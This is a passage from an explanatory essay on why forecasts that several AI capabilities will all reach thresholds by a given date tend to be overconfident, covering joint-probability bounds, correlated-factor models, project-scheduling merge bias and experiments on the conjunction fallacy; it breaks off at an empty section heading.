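# Overconfidence in forecasts of large gains in several capabilities at once

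## What a forecast about several capabilities claims

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on several capabilities improving by the same date. A capability is a skill or a measurable level of performance, such as solving programming tasks to a stated standard. For instance, someone who expects AI to take over most software work within a few years probably imagines a system that can write code, plan long projects, handle vague instructions, catch its own mistakes and run cheaply enough to be worth using. The forecast fails if any one of these five capabilities comes late.

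Suppose a forecaster gives each of the five capabilities an 80% chance of reaching some threshold by the end of 2030. Each 80% is a single-capability forecast (statisticians call it marginal), which is a probability or range for one capability alone. A joint forecast is a probability or range for several capabilities together, such as the chance that all five reach their thresholds by that date. That chance can't be calculated from the five single forecasts alone, because it also depends on how often the capabilities miss their thresholds together.

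If each of five skills has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all five arrive can be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how much their misses overlap. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each skill falls short in 20. If all five fall short in the same 20 futures, perhaps because investment dried up and everything slowed down, then all five arrive in the other 80, and the joint probability is 80%. If no two skills ever fall short together, with coding missing in futures 1 to 20, planning in futures 21 to 40, and so on, then one skill falls short in every future, and the joint probability is zero. If the misses are independent, the joint probability is about 33%, and it rises towards 80% the more the misses tend to coincide.

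### The limits on a joint probability

The same reasoning works for any number of capabilities. George Boole had the essentials in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived the general rule in 1935. For k capabilities with single probabilities p₁ to pₖ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ probability of all k ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

The upper limit holds because the chance that every capability arrives cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one does. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one capability misses is no larger than the sum of their individual chances of missing. The chance that none misses is therefore at least one minus that sum. If five capabilities each have a 20% chance of missing, the sum is 100% and the lower limit is zero.

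| Probability for each of five capabilities | Lowest possible joint probability | Highest possible joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

At 80% the limits are too far apart to rule out much. They become informative only when the forecaster is nearly sure of every component, and even then a longer list can widen them again. With ten capabilities at 90% each, the lower limit is back at zero. When the probabilities are unequal, the upper limit is the lowest of them. If the five are 95%, 90%, 80%, 80% and 60%, the joint probability is between 5% and 60%, and more confidence about the coding skill at 95% would not raise the upper limit.

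The limits provide a simple consistency check. A forecaster who puts 80% on one component and 85% on the whole set has made an arithmetical mistake, which anyone can spot before 2030. The check can't catch errors in the individual forecasts. If the true chance for one of the five is 50%, the true chance for the whole set is at most 50%, regardless of the forecaster's estimates.

### Deciding what counts as a threshold

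Most thresholds in AI forecasting refer to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers five benchmarks relevant to AI research, including OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions) and FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check). Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. A system with a two-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need far less time, or more.

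The phrase "expert level" can leave a forecast's threshold vague. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions from late 2023. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experts with PhD-level knowledge of the field scored 65% on it, or 74% after discounting mistakes they had identified themselves, while the best model at the time scored 39%. "Expert level on GPQA" could therefore mean either 65% or 74%. Although one such ambiguity matters little, five in a joint forecast can easily decide whether it comes true.

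### Three targets that people confuse

A forecaster who talks about AI becoming good at many things may be predicting whether every capability will pass its threshold by a given date, when the last of them will pass, or what the average score across all of them will be.

The date target and the every-threshold target are closely related, since all five skills arrive by the end of 2030 exactly when the last one arrives by the end of 2030. A full forecast of the last date therefore includes a joint probability for every year. Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of its users, has asked since 2020 when the first general AI system will arrive. In August 2025 the median answer on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with a quarter of the probability before the end of November 2027 and another quarter after December 2041. Read as joint probabilities,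 that is 25% by late 2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 75% by the end of 2041. (On Metaculus' question list of July 2026 the median was October 2032.)

The median date for completing a set of capabilities can never be earlier than the latest of the individual medians, and it is usually later. Suppose each of five capabilities has a median arrival date of 2030. Each has a 50% chance of arriving by then, so by the limits above, the chance that all five arrive by then is at most 50% and could be zero. People go wrong when they infer from the individual medians that the whole set should be complete in about 2030.

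An average can be high even when some capabilities are weak. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains from a standard psychological theory of human abilities and gave each one 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but less than half of the available marks in five domains, including zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and retain them. A forecast of "over 50% on average by 2025" would therefore have been right, while a forecast of "over 50% in every domain by 2025" would have been badly wrong.

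Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average for this reason and replaces it with a family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ the formula is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, in which a high score in one domain can fully offset a low score in another. As p falls, low scores count for more. The geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean is the case p = −1, and as p approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati calculates GPT-5's score as 58% with the ordinary mean, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The 16% is somewhat suspect because he replaces a score of zero with a tiny positive number. Without that substitution, the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero.

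Requiring every capability to reach its threshold is the extreme case of this family. If all the capabilities share one threshold, they all reach it exactly when the lowest score does. Fourati considers the minimum impractical as a measure of progress because it rises only when the weakest domain improves. That is a fair objection to a progress measure, but whether a joint forecast comes true does depend on the weakest domain, and gains elsewhere don't help. If memory storage in the published GPT-5 scores rose from 0% to 30%, the ordinary mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

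The required level of performance is a separate choice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also uses ten faculties, but it compares a system with a sample of people on each one and reports the results separately, as a profile. A system might beat the median person on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Both are joint targets over the same ten capabilities, but systems could reach them many years apart. A target for the average and a target for every capability coincide only at the top of the scale, because an average of 100% requires 100% on each capability.

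### One system or several

The example of the five skills also leaves open whether a single system must have all of them or whether it is enough for each skill to exist in some system.

By about the end of 2024, AI could do olympiad mathematics at silver-medal level and answer GPQA questions better than experts, but with different systems. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with 28 of 42 points. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts that they needed experts to translate the problems into formal language first, and then days of computation. General-purpose reasoning models overtook the experts on GPQA within roughly a year of the benchmark's construction. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think won gold with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the human time limit. Broad professional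 work still lagged. On GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, graders rated the best 2025 model's output as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of cases.

Some forecasting questions specify that a single system must have all the capabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. One question, which Hadshar reproduces in a post written with the institute, concerned when a unified AI system would first meet four criteria. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median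 was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. Without the word "unified", a specialised game-playing program could have met the last criterion and a chatbot the others, and an earlier date would have been reasonable.

Requiring one system to have all the skills also changes the limits on the joint probability. Suppose the five single forecasts are 95% each, and each means that at least one system has the skill. The probability that all five skills exist, possibly in separate systems, is then at least 75%. The probability that one system has all five can still be as high as 95%, but it can also be as low as zero. Question writers also have to decide whether a product that passes each job to a different model counts as one system, and whether it must meet a cost limit at the same settings that produce its high scores.

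### Calibration, overconfidence and optimism

Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. For example, events they give an 80% probability happen about four times in five. Judging whether someone is well calibrated takes a record of many forecasts.

Well-calibrated forecasters can also differ in accuracy. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* compares AI forecasting programs with professional human forecasters. The best program and the professionals were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that did not. A forecaster can be well calibrated on single capabilities but not on sets of them. Someone whose 80% forecasts for single capabilities come true four times in five may give every set of five an 80% chance of arriving complete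 when only a third do, or a 33% chance when most do.

Forecasters usually give an interval for a quantity or date, which shows how sure they are in a way that a single best guess doesn't. An 80% interval is a range that should contain the outcome four times in five. If someone's 80% interval for next year's best score on a benchmark is 40% to 70%, they think there is a one in five chance that the score will fall outside that range. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked his readers for 90% intervals about AI in 2027 and 2030 instead of single best guesses.

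Overconfidence here means stating more certainty than the record or the evidence supports, through intervals that are too narrow or probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%. Optimism, a different fault, means centring a forecast on more or faster progress than occurs. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three things. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. *Overplacement*, which matters less here, is wrongly ranking yourself above other people. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that your beliefs are accurate. Overconfidence about AI capabilities is overprecision, while optimism is closer to overestimation. Overprecision is also the most persistent of the three. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review,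 people's 90% intervals contained the right answer less than half the time.

Three imaginary forecasters illustrate how one of the two faults can occur without the other. Each forecaster predicts the year in which each of 100 AI milestones will be reached, with an 80% interval for every prediction.

- Ana's best guesses are too early about as often as they are too late, but only 50 of the outcomes fall inside her intervals. She is overconfident without being optimistic.
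- Ben's best guesses run two years early on average. His intervals are wide, though, and 80 outcomes fall inside them. He is optimistic and not overconfident.
- Carla expects slow progress and gives narrow intervals far in the future. Most of the milestones arrive before her intervals even begin. She is overconfident, and the opposite of optimistic.

Real forecasters have made mistakes like Carla's. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and that many forecasters considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that the actual result was in the far right tail of their distributions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*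 reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Experts in the field gave 8.6%. One such surprise could easily be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. But superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the outcomes on three other AI benchmarks, which makes bad luck a less plausible explanation.

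The same people erred in the other direction, toward optimism, on climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. Whether they were also overconfident depends on how wide their intervals were, which the median doesn't show.

A single probability has a similar drawback. Moore and Healy point out that most studies of overestimation asked people how sure they were of each separate answer, a design that makes overestimation and overprecision impossible to tell apart. The same problem arises when a forecaster gives a 90% probability that all five skills will arrive by 2030. If any of them hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster's best guess may have been too early, or it may have been reasonable but with too little uncertainty around it. An interval for the date of the last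 arrival would at least record both the best guess and the uncertainty.

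## How separate uncertainties combine

A forecaster has to say how the five skills, at 80% each, depend on each other to get a single joint probability rather than a range. The calculation also depends on the target, which might be the chance that all five arrive by 2030, the date when the last one arrives, or the total time for five steps that must happen in sequence. The figures below for the five skills are calculated from invented inputs and are not estimates from any publication.

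### Multiplying probabilities

Take 100 equally likely futures and suppose coding arrives by 2030 in 80 of them. Suppose planning also arrives in 69 of those 80. The conditional probability of planning given coding (the probability of one event given that another has happened) is then 69/80, or 86%. Multiplying 80% by 86% gives 69%, the chance that both arrive. A third skill will be missing in some of those 69 futures, a fourth in some of the remainder, and so on. For any k events A₁ to Aₖ:

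P(all k) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₖ | all the others)

The product rule gives the probability that all five skills arrive, whether or not they are related. It multiplies the probability of the first skill by the probability of each later skill, given that the earlier ones have arrived. If the skills are independent, the arrival of coding doesn't change the probability of planning, so every factor is 80% and the product is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

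Suppose instead that, out of 1,000 futures, the number in which every gain so far has arrived falls to 800 after the first capability, then to 687, 611, 556 and 514. The chance of each gain, given the earlier ones, is then 80%, 86%, 89%, 91% and 92%, and the chance of all five is 51%. These chances rise because each success is evidence that conditions are good for the rest. Failures are also evidence, so planning arrives in 687 of the 800 futures where coding arrived, but in only 113 of the 200 where it didn't.

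The most common mistake is to multiply the individual probabilities of each gain instead of the conditional ones. But few people can easily estimate how likely a gain in a fifth skill is given gains in the other four, so forecasters often get the conditional probabilities from a model.

### One common factor

The simplest useful model has a common factor, an unobserved quantity that affects every capability. It might stand for investment, computing power or the general pace of research. Suppose there are five capabilities and two equally likely worlds. In the good world, investment continues and each capability has a 95% chance of arriving by 2030. In the bad world, each has a 65% chance. Each capability still has an 80% chance overall, and within either world the capabilities are independent. All five arrive with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% in the good world and 0.65⁵ ≈ 12% in the bad one, so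 the joint probability is about 44%. A forecaster who multiplied the five 80% chances together would get 33%.

The general version replaces the two worlds with a continuous range. Each skill gets a score made up of a shared part z and a private part ε, both drawn from the standard bell curve:

score = √ρ · z + √(1 − ρ) · ε

The skill arrives if its score is above a threshold, which the forecaster sets so that each skill arrives with probability p. The number ρ is the correlation between any two scores. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and in this model it runs from 0 (no shared part) to 1 (nothing but the shared part). The joint probability is

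P(all k) = ∫ φ(z) · Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ · z) / √(1 − ρ) )ᵏ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with area p to its left. For p = 80%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.84.

Each value of z corresponds to one possible world. Within a world the skills are independent, so the chance that all k arrive is the chance that one arrives, raised to the power k. The overall chance that all k arrive is the average of this result over all worlds, with each world weighted by φ(z).

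With a correlation of 0.5, each skill has an 88% chance of arriving if the world is the middle one (z = 0), and there is a 54% chance that all five arrive. Those chances are 99% and 93% in a world one standard deviation better, and 58% and 6% in a world one standard deviation worse. Averaged over all worlds, the chance that all five arrive is 51%. The rising factors in the example above come from the same model.

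| Correlation between scores | All five arrive | Some but not all | None arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 63% | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 46% | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 21% | 11% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Positive correlation makes it more likely that all five skills arrive and also more likely that none do. If two skills each have a fixed 80% chance of arriving, raising the chance that both arrive by one percentage point also raises the chance that neither arrives by one point, and lowers the chance that only one arrives by two points. With more than two skills, the same pattern holds for bell-curve scores like these, but not for every kind of dependence.

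*A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (Bansal, Goud and Majumdar, 2026) simulates two companies that might go bankrupt within two years. Raising the starting correlation between the companies from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the chance that both failed from 3.4% to 5.4%, and the chance that both survived from 74.3% to 76.2%. Each company's own risk of failure did not change.

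The table also covers the case where each skill has only a 20% chance of arriving, if the first and last columns of figures are swapped. The probability that all five arrive is then 0.03% if they are independent and 2.4% at a correlation of 0.5, about 75 times as high. Someone who assumes independence can therefore badly misjudge the chance of large gains in every capability at once, even if their forecast for each one is right.

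The rarer the events, the less correlation it takes to make them much more likely to happen together than if they were independent. Banks use the one-factor formula to estimate how many loans might default together, with the sign of z reversed because a borrower defaults when the score is low. For borrowers who each have a 2% chance of default and a correlation of 0.164, *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution* (van der Burgt, 2026) gives a 0.094% chance that two particular borrowers both default, compared with 0.04% if they were independent. For five borrowers, the model gives about 1.6 in a million and independence about 3 in a billion, so a fairly weak correlation makes it roughly 500 times as likely that all five default.

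### What the correlation refers to

The one-factor formula uses the correlation between the underlying scores, not between the yes-or-no outcomes. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) is about loans, but its formula for the correlation between outcomes works for any pair of events. For two events with the same probability p, it is (P(both) − p²) / (p(1 − p)). For two skills at 80% with a score correlation of 0.5, the outcome correlation is only 0.29. For van der Burgt's borrowers it is about 0.03. A forecaster who put the correlation between past outcomes straight into the one-factor formula would get a joint probability that was too low.

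A shared error, meaning a mistake with one cause that moves several forecasts in the same direction, can produce correlation even if the capabilities themselves are unrelated. For example, a forecaster who has misjudged how fast computing power will grow has misjudged all five skills together. The same problem occurs in experiments that compare several treatments with one control group. If the control group happens to do badly, every treatment looks good. *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* (2026) handles these comparisons with the same kind of integral, with the control group's result as the common factor and a correlation of 0.5.

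The skills can also have different probabilities. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) gives a version in which each event has its own probability and its own sensitivity to the common factor, so the k-th power becomes a product of k different terms. For skills at 95%, 90%, 80%, 80% and 60%, the joint probability is 33% under independence, 48% at a correlation of 0.5 and 60% at a correlation of 1. Correlation raises the joint probability less here than in the equal case because the joint probability can't exceed the 60% probability of the least likely skill.

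The one-factor model uses a bell curve for the shared part, which may make extreme worlds too rare. *Correlation breakdown, copula credit default models and arbitrage* (2009) shows that all models of this general type give the same joint probability as each other when dependence is at its maximum, and also when there is none. The choice of model therefore affects only the rows between the top and bottom of the table.

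The model also can't represent skills that compete, as they might if progress on planning took researchers away from coding. Such negative correlation would push the joint probability below 33%. The correlation has a lower limit, because five skills can't all move opposite to one another. Bansal and colleagues give the lowest correlation that every pair among n quantities can share as −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five.

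### When the last capability arrives

The same dependence matters when forecasters give a date instead of a probability. The date of the last arrival is the maximum of the five separate dates, so a forecaster can find its distribution by repeating the calculation above for each possible date.

Suppose each of five skills has a median arrival time of 4 years from now and an 80% interval from 1.3 to 12 years. The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so a wait of more than three times the median is as likely as a wait of less than a third of it. The median for the last arrival is the date by which there is a 50% chance that all five skills have arrived. If the skills are independent, each needs an 87% chance of having arrived by then, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. Each skill reaches 87% after about 10.5 years, so that is the median for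 the last arrival.

| Correlation (of log waiting times) | Median, first arrival | Median, last arrival | 80% interval, last arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 years | 10.5 years | 5.3 to 23 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.2 to 21 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 4 years | 1.3 to 12 years |

The wait for all five skills is 10.5 years, longer than anyone in this example expects any particular skill to take, because any of the five could be slow. Correlation between the arrival times brings them closer together, so the last skill arrives sooner and the first arrives later.

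Correlation between the capabilities makes a very fast outcome much more likely. The chance that all five capabilities are ready within two years is about 0.04% if they are independent and 2.6% at a correlation of 0.5. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence would put the typical date too late and nearly rule out the early scenario.

When a step can't start until several others finish, project managers call the resulting delay merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a building that can open only after an electrical test and a plumbing test. Each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, and GAO puts the chance that both do at 36%. Adding a third test with the same 60% chance lowers the figure to 22%. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which GAO doesn't mention. If the tests' finishing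 times had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same contractor ran both, the figure for two tests would be 44%.

GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging tasks and was already five days behind. If 57 independent tasks each had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all of them would be on time is only 56%.

Critics of PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, identified this bias in the 1960s. The US Navy developed this planning method in 1957 and 1958 and used it for the Polaris missile. Planners estimated an average duration for each task, found the chain of tasks with the longest total, and took that total as the project's expected duration. This ignores the cases where another chain turns out to take longer. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, pointed out that PERT's estimate of the average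 duration is therefore too optimistic or, at best, correct.

Van Slyke measured the error by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random sets of inputs and reading the forecast from the spread of results. In one experiment he simulated identical tasks running in parallel, each taking 10 units of time on average with a standard deviation of 1. PERT would have given a finish time of 10 regardless of the number of tasks, but the average across 10,000 runs was 10.55 with two tasks, 11.24 with five and 11.65 with ten.

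The bias was small when one task was expected to take much longer than the others. A second task averaging 8 units raised the expected finish only from 10 to 10.04, while one averaging 9.5 raised it to 10.35. In the AI example, a skill that is almost certain to arrive early can therefore be left out of the calculation with little effect on the result. The bias also shrank as routes shared more tasks. In simulations of two routes that each took about 50 units, the average finish fell from 51.24 towards 50 as the overlap grew.

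Researchers disagreed somewhat about how much this mattered in practice. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, analysed the method's sources of error one by one. According to Sullivan and Hayya's summary of the results in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (1978), the average duration could be wrong by as much as 33% in extreme cases, but by less than 5% or 10% in realistic ones. This is reassuring for a construction schedule but much less so for AI forecasts, because the bias grows with the uncertainty about each part. Van Slyke's five tasks had a standard deviation of a tenth of their length, and merging delayed the finish by 12%. In the AI example, the upper end of each interval is nine times the lower end, and merging moves the median from 4 years to 10.5.

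### Stages that follow one another

Some forecasts add together the durations of successive stages. An AI system might first have to master short programming tasks, then long projects, then work without supervision. One of the models behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, works this way.

The averages of the stages always add. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add too, but with an extra covariance term for each pair of stages, which is positive if they tend to run late together:

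Var(X₁ + … + Xₖ) = sum of the k variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs

Suppose a project has five stages, and the length of each has a standard deviation of one year. If the stages are independent, the total has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2 years, because a fast stage often offsets a slow one. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the ten pairs add another 10 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to 3.9 years. At a correlation of 1, the stages don't offset each other at all, and the standard deviation is 5 years. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast that assumes independence has the right average but an interval only a little over half as wide as it should be, which is overconfidence in the strict sense.

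Splitting a forecast into more stages makes this worse. If the stages are independent, the spread of the total shrinks toward zero relative to its length as stages are added. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) replaces independence with a model in which one random factor multiplies the length of every task in a project. A bad manager or a difficult client, for example, might make every task take 40% longer. The relative spread of the total then never falls below that of the shared factor, however many tasks there are.

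Trietsch and Baker tested independence on two groups of real projects. For each project, they calculated where the actual total fell in the range predicted under independence. In a group of five, two totals fell below the 1st percentile and one above the 99th, so the forecasts were overconfident in both directions. In a group of nine, eight projects would have missed deadlines they supposedly had a 90% chance of meeting. Trietsch and Baker attribute that result mainly to optimistic estimates and less to the assumption of independence. In a simulation that used the other projects as history and let each project have its own average, eight of the nine met their 90% deadlines. Fourteen projects from one organisation's records is a small sample, but the two groups show overconfidence and optimism separately.

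Unlike averages, medians generally don't add. Suppose each of five stages has a median of 1 year and an 80% interval from 4 months to 3 years. A stage can overrun by far more than it can finish early, so its average duration is longer than its median, at about 1.4 years. Adding the medians gives 5 years, while adding the averages gives 7.2. If the stages are independent, their total is less skewed than any one stage, so its median is proportionally closer to its average, at about 6.5 years. Someone who added the five medians would be about a year and a half too optimistic, even though each estimate was sound.

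That figure comes from the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, a standard shortcut that Trietsch and Baker describe. It adds the averages and variances of the stages, then treats the total as lognormal with that average and variance. If the stages are independent, the 80% interval is 3.7 to 11.5 years. If the logarithms of the durations have a correlation of 0.5, the variance also includes the covariances, and the median is 5.8 years with an 80% interval of 2.4 to 13.6 years.

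If the stages are perfectly dependent, each percentile of the total is the sum of the same percentile for each stage. When one stage takes its median time, they all do, so the median total is exactly 5 years. The 80% interval runs from 1 year 8 months to 15 years, five times the ends of the interval for a single stage. The chance of finishing all five stages within 3 years is 28%, compared with less than 5% if they are independent, and the chance of taking more than 15 years is 10%, compared with about 3%. So correlation lowers the median of a skewed total and makes both extremes more likely.

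### When the correlation is itself uncertain

Forecasters rarely know the correlation well, and two people who agree completely about each skill can still disagree a lot about the set. More evidence about any one skill would not settle that disagreement. If one believes the correlation is 0.1 and the other 0.9, they will put the chance of all five arriving by 2030 at 37% and 69%, respectively. For the waiting times above, their medians for the last arrival will be about 10 years and 5.5 years.

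A forecaster who is unsure which correlation to use should calculate the joint probability for each plausible one, then average the results, weighted by how likely each correlation is. Bansal and colleagues do this for companies, with a correlation that drifts over time. Suppose the forecaster thinks 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely. The chance that all five skills arrive is then the average of 37%, 51% and 69%, or 52%, which is almost the same as the 51% from using the middle correlation alone.

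The chance that none arrive is the average of 0.15%, 2.4% and 11%, or 4.4%, nearly double the 2.4% for a correlation of 0.5. Most of it comes from the one-in-three chance that the correlation is 0.9. By the same arithmetic, five gains with a 20% chance each have a 4.4% chance of all arriving, while a forecaster who assumed a correlation of 0.5 would have said 2.4%.

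## How people misjudge combined events, in both directions

People usually estimate the chance of several things happening together by intuition, and they tend to put it too high. Those who instead split the outcome into a long list of steps and multiply the probabilities often put it too low. Experiments since the 1970s support the first claim fairly well, but the second rests mostly on argument and a few well-known cases.

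### Betting on repeated draws

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested the first claim in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Her participants chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Three of the gambles involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw.

| Gamble | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
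| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most participants preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven tries. Both times they chose the gamble they were less likely to win, though the chances differed by only about two percentage points. In both cases, their estimates leaned towards the probability of red on each separate draw, which was 90% for seven reds in a row and 10% for at least one red in seven tries.

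In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed this result to anchoring, in which people start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In another, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in the opposite order. The right answer is 40,320. The students apparently did the first few multiplications and then adjusted the partial result too little.

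A forecaster who gives each of five AI skills an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 could anchor in the same way, starting at 80% and coming down to perhaps 70% for all five. That would be far too high if the skills were independent, since the chance of all five would then be 33%, but about right if they were strongly correlated. The marble experiments show that people adjust too little when they know the events are independent, but they can't show how large the error is in forecasts about AI.

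Anchoring may also explain why people's ranges are too narrow. People who start from a best guess and adjust outward tend to stop too soon. In most of the studies available in 1974, ranges that should have missed the answer 2% of the time missed it about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman tested two ways of asking about 24 quantities, such as the flying distance from New Delhi to Beijing. One group named values that they thought had a 10% chance of lying beyond the truth, and 24% of them did. A second group saw those values and stated the odds. Events to which this group gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. So people were overconfident when they produced the values and slightly underconfident when they only judged them.

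### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone, which breaks the upper limit on a joint probability. They described a 31-year-old woman called Linda, outspoken and very bright, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers removed the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combination as less likely, so the mistake came from how well "feminist" fitted the description.

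Experts also made the error of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. In a similar task, 103 physicians ranked the symptoms a patient might have. On average, they rated an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of direct comparisons.

In July 1982 the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the same suspension would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high. These averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few large answers. On a question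 about oil, the average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The invasion may also have given the second group a good reason for a break in relations that the first group hadn't thought of. If so, the first group underestimated the chance of the simple event, and the second group's figure could have been reasonable. Still, the two averages can't both be right, and a planner who received only the longer scenario would have been more worried than one who received only the shorter.

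People find detailed scenarios convincing because the details supply causes. They can easily imagine how an invasion would lead to a diplomatic break, so the break seems likely once the invasion has happened. To estimate the chance of both events, they have to multiply the chance of a break after an invasion by the chance of an invasion, but Tversky and Kahneman suggest that they anchor on the first figure instead. In support of this, 58% of students asked about a randomly chosen man wrongly said he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man, which removed the link between age and heart attacks.

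An AI scenario can work the same way. In one such scenario, better coding agents speed up research, the research fixes long-term planning, and competition then drives down the cost. Each step gives the reader a reason to expect the next, but it is also another thing that has to happen. Someone who had never considered that coding agents could speed up research might sensibly raise their forecast for planning, but that gives them no reason to think the whole story is more likely than its least likely part.

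People may also prefer detailed forecasts because such forecasts are more useful if true. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is more informative than one of 3% to 12%, but less likely to be right. They doubt that this preference fully explains their results, since people made the same mistakes in numerical estimates and in bets. Still, the preference gives forecasters a reason to state narrow ranges and specific scenarios when an audience wants something to act on.

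The way a forecast is reported can also make a scenario seem more probable. LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked its members about a "rapid" scenario for AI in 2030 that contained several separate claims. A report on the panel first presented the result as a 23% probability. After criticism, this was corrected, according to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose this scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. A scenario can be the closest match without all its claims being true, so the probability that every claim comes true is a different number and may be much lower.

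### What survives better questions

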